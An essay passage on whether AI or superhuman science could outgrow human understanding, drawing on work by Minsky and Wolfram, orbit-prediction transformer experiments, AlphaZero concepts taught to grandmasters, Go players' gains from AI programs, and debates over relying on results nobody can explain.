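In *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, Ruelle (2022) argues that mathematics reflects how people think, which is slowly, in ordinary language and with little working memory. People therefore prefer short statements and give names to structures, such as groups and compact spaces, that nobody would notice in the axioms themselves. The usual axioms have infinitely many consequences, and mathematicians know only a small part of them, so Ruelle concludes that human mathematics is a rather limited view of the whole. There could be important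 theorems whose statements are too long and complicated for any person to take in. Ruelle contrasts these with the four colour theorem, whose statement people can understand even though they cannot grasp its proof.

Wolfram points out that human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while an artificial neural network can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", patterns of activity that group similar inputs. Most of them have no name in any language. A mind that could think with millions of concepts might describe the world more precisely than people can. Wolfram also gives an example of a task with too many parts for human brains, flying a quadcopter, which is a drone with four rotors. He says people could fly helicopters but couldn't control quadcopters until computers did most of the controlling.

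A made-up example shows how a scientific theory could outgrow working memory. Suppose a crop's yield depends on 20 genes, each of which comes in two versions. The size of the theory depends on how the genes interact:

| How the genes affect yield | Numbers needed besides a baseline |
|---|---|
| Each gene has its own separate effect | 20 |
| Pairs of genes also have joint effects | 210 |
| Groups of three do too | 1,350 |
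| Groups of every size do | 1,048,575 |

A person could learn the theory with 20 numbers. Nobody could keep 1,350 interacting effects in mind, but a machine could, and it might notice patterns among them that people would miss. Even a superintelligence would need more than a million plants to work out the theory with over a million numbers, because it would have to grow every possible combination of the genes. Superhuman theories of this kind are therefore most plausible when they have too many parts for a person to keep in mind but few enough to learn from the available evidence.

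Larger minds would also need to simplify. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, calculated in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets. A mind that treated each subset separately would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. To learn, a mind has to group features into objects, as people do. Wolfram likewise doubts that all the millions of concepts in a neural network are useful outside it, since some may just be by-products of how the network compresses its data.

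If a theory's parts do form groups, people can study and name one group at a time. This fits Chiang's story fairly well. In it, experiments by humans have recently confirmed one scholar's reading of ten-year-old metahuman papers on genetics, which suggests that people can work out some of the theory piece by piece.

### Prediction and control without compact laws

The metahumans might instead predict events extremely well without having any short law that explains them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) produced something like this on a small scale in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions scored above 0.9999 out of 1, even for solar systems it had not seen.

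Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They gave the model further training on examples of the forces and had it predict the rest. For each of five samples of solar systems, they used another program to find a formula that fitted the model's predictions. The five formulas were all different and all wrong, and three didn't include distance. When the program was applied to the predictions of a comparison model that had been given the masses, positions and velocities directly, it found Newton's law every time.

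The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the transformer had only the positions, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. But the positions reveal the distance, so its absence from three of the formulas is striking. The model seems to have learned many separate rules of thumb that work well for orbits but badly for anything else.

Djajadikerta argues that this would be a serious handicap. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced many separate laws of electricity and magnetism with a few equations. The equations also implied the existence of undetected waves, which became the basis of radio. A system trained on the electrical measurements of the time might have predicted similar measurements perfectly, but Djajadikerta thinks it would never have found radio.

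His other example involves data that leave out the cause. In London's 1849 cholera outbreak, William Farr found that people on lower ground were more likely to die, and he blamed bad air. Low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. An AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest, but the records contained nothing about germs in the water.

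This is a good argument against relying on a system that only fills gaps in existing records, but it is weaker against one that can also try things out. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using artificial evolution to look for a circuit that produced a regular electrical signal. One of the resulting circuits was a radio receiver that picked up the signal from nearby computers. So trial and error can find a use for radio waves without any theory of them, although a search that started before anyone had built a transmitter would have had much less to find. *Do aliens do physics?* (Whiteson, 2026) considers whether whole alien technologies could arise without theoretical understanding.

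It is also unclear how often good predictors will lack laws. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model started training with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous numbers, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model could use.

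When the model was given 100 of the planet's positions, its internal activity closely matched the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit. This resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' orbits as ellipses without explaining them by a force. When the model was given only the last two positions, its activity matched the gravitational force almost exactly, as in Newton's theory. Two positions are enough for Newton's approach because they give the planet's location and speed.

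The version that resembled Kepler made better predictions because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. This suggests that a good memory can reduce the need for a deeper law. If people look for short laws partly because they can't remember much, as Ruelle's argument implies, a mind with a vast memory might have less reason to look for them. This is only a possibility, since the experiment was small and concerned only one law. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a machine has found a law. Liu and colleagues could look for forces inside their model because they already knew about forces, but they would not have known how to look for a concept that no human had.

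If metahuman science is like this, Chiang's human scientists are in a better position than they think. A device that works must obey some physical principle, even if its makers don't know what that principle is. Humans who take the device apart might learn something the metahumans never did.

### A science in another medium

Human theories are all strings of symbols, and Wolpert asks whether some minds could use a form of mathematics that doesn't consist of such strings. Nobody can give an example, because any description of one would also be a string of symbols.

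The closest we can get is to imagine different ways of recording and sharing thoughts. Wolfram points out that humans think and speak one thing after another. He imagines a mind whose thoughts branch and merge in a network. Such a mind might find it natural to express a theory as a huge diagram. The metahumans' neural transfer might similarly pass on a whole pattern of thought at once.

The way research is done might change too. The blog post *How would science be different if humans were different?* suggests that people who could pass on perfect memories would hardly need to repeat one another's experiments. That seems doubtful, because a perfect memory of an experiment would include any mistake the experimenter hadn't noticed.

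Wolfram also gives a reason to expect that advanced minds would still use something like words. Brain activity is always changing, and no two brains have the same pattern of connections. A thought can survive for long, or pass from one brain to another, only if the thinker packages it into units that don't depend on these details. Separate concepts work well as such units, and he doesn't know of a continuous alternative that would work as generally.

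Diagrams and pictures can also be written as strings. A computer stores a small photograph as a string of about seven million zeros and ones. The string contains everything in the stored photograph, but nobody could recognise a friend by reading it. Metahuman theories might similarly be translated in full and still mean nothing to human readers. In that case, people could give the translation to a computer and have it make predictions.

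A medium that went beyond strings would have to hold something like a number whose endless digits follow no rule, and physicists don't know of any way to store or read one exactly. This counts against the idea, but Wolpert could reply that if such a medium exists, we should expect to be unable to imagine it. For the same reason, it is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter.

### Whether different minds would reach the same science

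How strange a superhuman science would be also depends on whether all intelligent beings tend to develop the same ideas. Minsky argued that they do, at least at first. All minds have limited time, space and materials, so they need ways to represent things, causes and goals. He also thought any mind searching through ideas will find the simplest ones early, and that some simple ideas have no near alternatives.

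Minsky based the second claim partly on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They listed the simplest Turing machines and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their data and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is a basic form of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that explores simple processes will find arithmetic long before it finds anything that resembles arithmetic but differs from it.

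The philosopher Nicholas Rescher took the opposite view. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he describes science as an interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so their bodies, senses and societies help shape it. *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* argues that aliens in the same universe could formulate their science differently from ours, study different topics and use different concepts. Wolfram gives a supporting example. Creatures that relied mainly on smell would pay less attention to geometry, which matters to us because light travels in straight lines, and more to how air and water carry odours.

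#### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is Minsky's best example, because it is so hard to change. Suppose someone removes the number 4 and says that 2 and 2 make 5. Then 5 has to be an even number, and so do 7 and 9. After enough corrections, all the old numbers are back under new names. If someone instead declares that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. People use a system of this kind whenever they say that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so Minsky goes too far in calling such systems useless for keeping track of real things. But clock arithmetic can't replace ordinary arithmetic, because people can't use it to count the hours that pass in a week.

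The experiment with Turing machines is weaker evidence than it looks. All these machines work on strings of separate symbols, and making a string longer is one of the simplest things they can do. So we can infer little from the result about a mind that doesn't think in strings. Wolfram notes that even the idea of an object might matter less to beings who experienced only flowing liquids. They might take a long time to start counting. But they would probably have repeated events to track, such as meals or tides, and once they counted, their numbers would behave like ours.

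Minsky seems right that different minds would agree about arithmetic, and Rescher seems right that they might study different parts of it. Any being with whole numbers also has prime numbers, whether or not it notices them, but it could build bridges and spacecraft without ever wondering how the primes are distributed.

#### Temperature

Temperature depends on who is measuring. In a gas, it measures the average energy of the molecules' random motion. A single molecule's energy typically differs from the average by about 80%. The average for a hundred molecules is typically off by about 8%, and the average for the roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules in a cubic centimetre of air is typically off by less than one part in a billion. People are so large that they notice only the steady average.

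*Science is indeed special* (Keaton, 2017) describes hypothetical microscopic creatures who live under our physics but can feel a single atom and see a single particle of light. Nothing in their world is smooth or gradual. They would notice individual collisions rather than warmth, so temperature would probably not be among their first scientific concepts. Wolfram argues more generally that the laws people have found depend partly on our being much larger than molecules and much smaller than the universe.

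Such creatures would still have good reasons to discover temperature later. To describe every molecule in a cubic centimetre of air, they would need about 1.5 × 10²⁰ numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its velocity. With the idea of temperature, they could predict most of what the gas does as a whole from a few numbers. This is Minsky's argument from limited resources, and it also applies to a superintelligence, because no mind could keep track of every molecule around it.

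Engineering would lead other kinds of minds to the concept of temperature. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and gives it off at 300 can turn at most half of the heat into work, whoever builds it. The minimum energy for erasing information also rises with temperature, so any civilisation that built very efficient computers would have to take temperature into account. Minds that start with different concepts might therefore come to share some of them if they need to solve the same problems.

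#### Evidence from machines

Today's AI systems learn from human writing, so their use of our concepts is poor evidence that other minds would use them. The orbit experiments are a better test, because their models were trained only on the positions of planets. The results are mixed. Liu and colleagues' models learned from the same kind of data but represented orbits with either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law, depending on how much of the past they could use. People had already found both, and mathematicians can derive the ellipses from the law. Vafa and colleagues' models ended up with formulas that match nothing in human physics, but those formulas were wrong.

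Minsky called his arguments very weak, and accepted that they may cover only the early stages of a mind's development, when it is still concerned with survival and controlling its surroundings. Beings far beyond that stage might share our arithmetic but have interests that make no sense to us. Researchers could test his claim further by training many different AI systems on measurements alone, with no human writing, and comparing the concepts the successful ones use. If very different systems kept arriving at the same unfamiliar concept, that would be good evidence that it reflects something in nature that people had missed.

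## Whether people could understand and use such a science

If very different machines kept arriving at the same unfamiliar concept, people would want to learn it. Whether they could learn it would depend partly on what counts as understanding, and some philosophers of science set a less demanding standard for it than one might expect.

### What it takes to understand a theory

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as a skill. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can only put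 numbers into the gas equation understands less, even though their answer is more precise.

By this standard, physicists understand quantum mechanics fairly well. They can't picture what it describes, but experienced ones can often sense that a result is wrong before they work out why.

De Regt also thinks that whether a theory is intelligible depends on who is using it. Physicists have valued different qualities in a theory, such as being easy to visualise, and their skills determine which qualities help them. So a machine's theory that means nothing to today's biologists might make sense to students who had worked with it from the start.

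According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, the philosopher Angela Potochnik sees science as the work of people with limited minds in an extremely complex world. They therefore idealise, which means they assume things they know to be false, such as that a slope has no friction, to bring out a simple pattern.

If she is right, a machine with a much larger memory could do without many of these simplifications, and people might find its most accurate theory useless. But the machine could give them a simplified version. In the earlier example of a crop whose yield depends on 20 genes, the genes' separate effects might account for most of the differences in yield. A breeder who learned only the separate effects would then understand the crop quite well, though not as well as the machine.

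Understanding comes in degrees. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* proposes measuring it roughly by how many circumstances a person can make predictions about and how precise those predictions are. Scientists must also be able to explain what they know, because people can often handle something well without being able to say how.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The best direct test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had taught itself chess without any human games.

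When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its internal activity that were stronger along the continuation it preferred than along worse ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept the ones that passed two tests:

- A weaker version of AlphaZero, saved earlier in its training, had to get better at using the concept after studying examples of it. At the start, this version had to agree with the finished program on less than a fifth of the positions.
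- The pattern had to be easier to build out of the activity that AlphaZero's games produce in the program than out of the activity that human games produce.

The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than one in fifty. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or worked in only one position.

Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world title, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, but nobody explained the ideas or said which concept a puzzle illustrated. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

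| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left the enemy king slightly exposed, which later made it worth giving up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, usually valued at six together. Each part of the plan was familiar, but the combination was new, and the grandmaster called the idea "not natural". The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

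Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but a cruder test that counts only rises and falls is less decisive. If the teaching had no effect, and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be rises about 5% of the time. The new puzzles may also have happened to be easier.

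A more serious weakness is that no grandmasters studied other positions for comparison. The four might have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for strange moves all the time. They did make that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from ones chosen to illustrate a concept.

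Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that the best players can pick up some of a machine's ideas from a few examples. We can't use it to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because the researchers chose ideas that seemed teachable. The grandmasters also learned to find moves rather than to explain them, and the researchers warn that their descriptions may not capture the full depth of these concepts.

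### What Go players learned

Go players have learned from machines in much larger numbers. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs followed in 2017.

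Players also started leaving known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. On the researchers' scale, a new move was on average about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one before the programs arrived, and about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

The professionals seem to have learned ideas that they could apply to new positions, although memorising the programs' moves could explain some of the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves improved too. The quality of moves after the twentieth also rose, and by that point 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence.

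The programs probably caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which players began improving after developers released a free program in 2017, and younger players gained more than older ones. In another study, players in the South Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly.

However, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined the first two moves of 118,348 human games going back to 1600 and found that AI had caused only a modest and brief disruption. This doesn't contradict Shin and colleagues, who looked at the first 60 moves.

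In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly separate parts of the board depend on one another. Since 2016 professionals have played more entangled positions, closer to those that programs play, although the trend began around 2008. In evenly balanced games, people make more errors as positions become more entangled, while the programs' error rate stays low. Professionals have evidently learned to enter such positions but still handle them less well than programs do.

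Go is also unusually easy to learn from a machine. A player at home can try a move and see within seconds how the program rates it, while a biologist testing a machine's idea about cells may wait months for one result.

### Relying on results that nobody follows

People don't have to understand a result to use it, but they need some reason to rely on it. They can check it formally, test whether it works, or trust the machine's track record.

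Formal checking is the most reliable of these, and it is how mathematicians came to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its weak point is the translation between human ideas and computer code, as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) notes. If someone's definition of a prime number in Lean accidentally included 1, Lean would accept valid proofs about the wrong set of numbers. Mathematicians can guard against this by reading the definitions.

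Medicine and materials science have no equivalent, because nobody has a complete list of axioms for a liver or a steel beam. A computer could check that a recommended dose follows from a model of the liver, but it could not check that real livers behave like the model.

In these fields people mostly rely on testing. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. But a test covers only the patients, doses and periods included in it. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that it will kill no one in a trial where 3,000 people take it. If ten million people then took the drug, about a thousand would die from it.

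Materials raise a further problem. Engineers can't wait 50 years to find out whether a new alloy lasts that long, so they often heat a sample to make it age faster and use the result to calculate how long the alloy would last at normal temperatures. The calculation works only if the alloy fails in the same way at both temperatures, and engineers need some understanding of the alloy to know whether it does. This kind of test is therefore least reliable for a material that nobody understands.

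Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, observes that chess players accept a program's move because the program wins, even when strong grandmasters can't explain the move. A chess program can have a record of millions of games under rules that never change, but a system that designs drugs would have far fewer results. Even if one in ten of its recommendations were wrong, it would have a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. Its success with antibiotics also might not carry over to drugs for the brain.

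Someone also has to compile the record by testing the results, so trust can't fully replace testing. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, add that a machine's past accuracy doesn't guarantee that it shares our aims. They want a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being checked, and they think this currently requires people who understand the subject.

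### The legibility problem

Discoveries could also go to waste because nobody can interpret them. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* argues that a discovery becomes useful only when people turn it into something like a treatment, a material or a policy, which requires laboratories, hospitals and regulators to understand it. AI systems might express their findings in concepts unlike ours, or write mainly for other AI systems, leaving a mass of results that no institution can read.

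Understanding a theory that a neural network produces is a different problem from finding out what happens inside the network. Researchers might know exactly how the network works and still be unable to follow the theory.

The essay calls for public collections of AI findings and for AI systems designed to explain discoveries rather than make them, but it doesn't propose slowing down.

The warning is plausible, but its claim that people can't use discoveries they can't interpret is too strong. Millions of people have taken the essay's own example, the diabetes drug metformin, although nobody fully understands how it works. A regulator needs to know what is in a drug, what dose to give and what happened in the trials, and none of that requires a theory of the disease. The problem would be worse for discoveries that people can't test easily, such as advice on how to run an economy, or if there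 were too many discoveries to test. The essay mentions a short story in which AI produces eight million papers a day, and no agency could test even a small fraction of those.

If a system explained discoveries that people couldn't understand directly, they couldn't check its explanations against the originals. They could instead test whether studying an explanation helped people do better on new cases, as Schut and colleagues did with chess grandmasters. This would rule out useless explanations, but people might occasionally accept a false one, as they accepted Ptolemy's astronomy for centuries.

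### Whether science has to be understood

Even if people could safely use results they didn't understand, some would say science had lost its purpose. The Leiden Declaration, which more than 2,600 people have signed and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, says that a proof provides both certainty that a conclusion is true and an understanding of why. It warns that automation could cause a permanent loss of understanding, and suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that machines produce. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), by a co-author of the declaration, calls the expansion of human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

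Hamid's *Science with ASI* illustrates this view with an oracle that says the Riemann hypothesis is true but gives no proof. Mathematicians who only needed the answer would be satisfied, but most would still want to know why it was true. If the oracle then supplied a proof they could check, they would have many questions about its new ideas. People reacted to the real proof in much the same way.

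Heidari and Mohseni extend the argument to all of science. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so their case doesn't depend on its present faults. In their view, one indispensable aim of science is an understanding that people share and pass on to each new generation. They give three reasons:

- Understanding is valuable in itself.
- It helps people notice and correct mistakes, including those of the machines they rely on.
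- A society can't really govern itself if it can't question the knowledge it acts on.

They would therefore let researchers delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community could still explain, defend and challenge the results, and kept the skills to do so. People would also have to decide which questions matter and what the answers mean for human aims.

The philosopher Alexander Bird has argued that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. On this opposing view, each correct result is progress even if no one can explain it. Heidari and Mohseni prefer Finnur Dellsén's view that science progresses by increasing understanding, so they count a correct result that no one can explain only as potential progress.

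People can also value understanding and still want machines to do much of the research. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) call understanding nature the central aim of science, but they support developing AI scientists, provided that institutions change to reward understanding rather than the number of papers.

### A cure that nobody can explain

Suppose a machine designs a drug for pancreatic cancer. In a large trial, 80% of the patients who take it are alive five years later, compared with 13% of those who don't, but nobody can explain why it works.

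Both sides would let doctors prescribe the drug. Heidari and Mohseni would have scientists record it as "verified" but not yet "understood", and give priority to finding out how it works. The Leiden Declaration covers only mathematics, and its reasoning doesn't transfer well to drugs. A proof that nobody understands lacks one of the two things mathematicians want from proofs, but patients mainly want a drug to make them better.

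The main disagreement is about how to do the research. Suppose the drug would arrive three years later if people had to understand each step. Pancreatic cancer kills more than 450,000 people a year worldwide, so the delay could lead to around a million deaths. Heidari and Mohseni would allow researchers to put off understanding, but only if the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process approves, the researchers disclose it and explaining the result later gets priority. But by this standard the stakes are exceptional in much of medicine, because many common diseases kill hundreds of thousands of people a year. The rule would do little to protect understanding in medicine if the exception covers all of these diseases, and it could lead to a great many deaths if it doesn't.

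Understanding could still save lives later. If some patients relapsed after ten years, doctors who knew how the drug worked would know better which patients to monitor and what to change. A reliable machine could give the same advice, so this benefit shrinks as machines improve. Heidari and Mohseni concede that this reason would count for less if people could confirm that AI systems were reliable and shared human aims. Their other two reasons would still apply.

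Those two reasons seem too weak to justify withholding a cure. Hardly anyone would let a patient die for the sake of understanding, even though it may be valuable in itself. Patients can also choose freely without knowing how a drug works, as they do when they accept an anaesthetic because they know its risks. The argument about self-government is much stronger when a machine recommends changing a whole society, because people who disagreed would need to understand the reasons for the change to argue against them. In pure mathematics, understanding is often most of a result's value, so it makes sense for mathematicians to insist on it.

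People can both use the cure and understand it, as long as some of them are still able to understand it. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well and were worse at finding errors, without saving much time. Jeannot fears that institutions will train fewer scientists if a machine can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years. Within a generation, people might then be unable to follow results that today's specialists could have learned. This would look like a limit of the human mind, although better training could reverse it.
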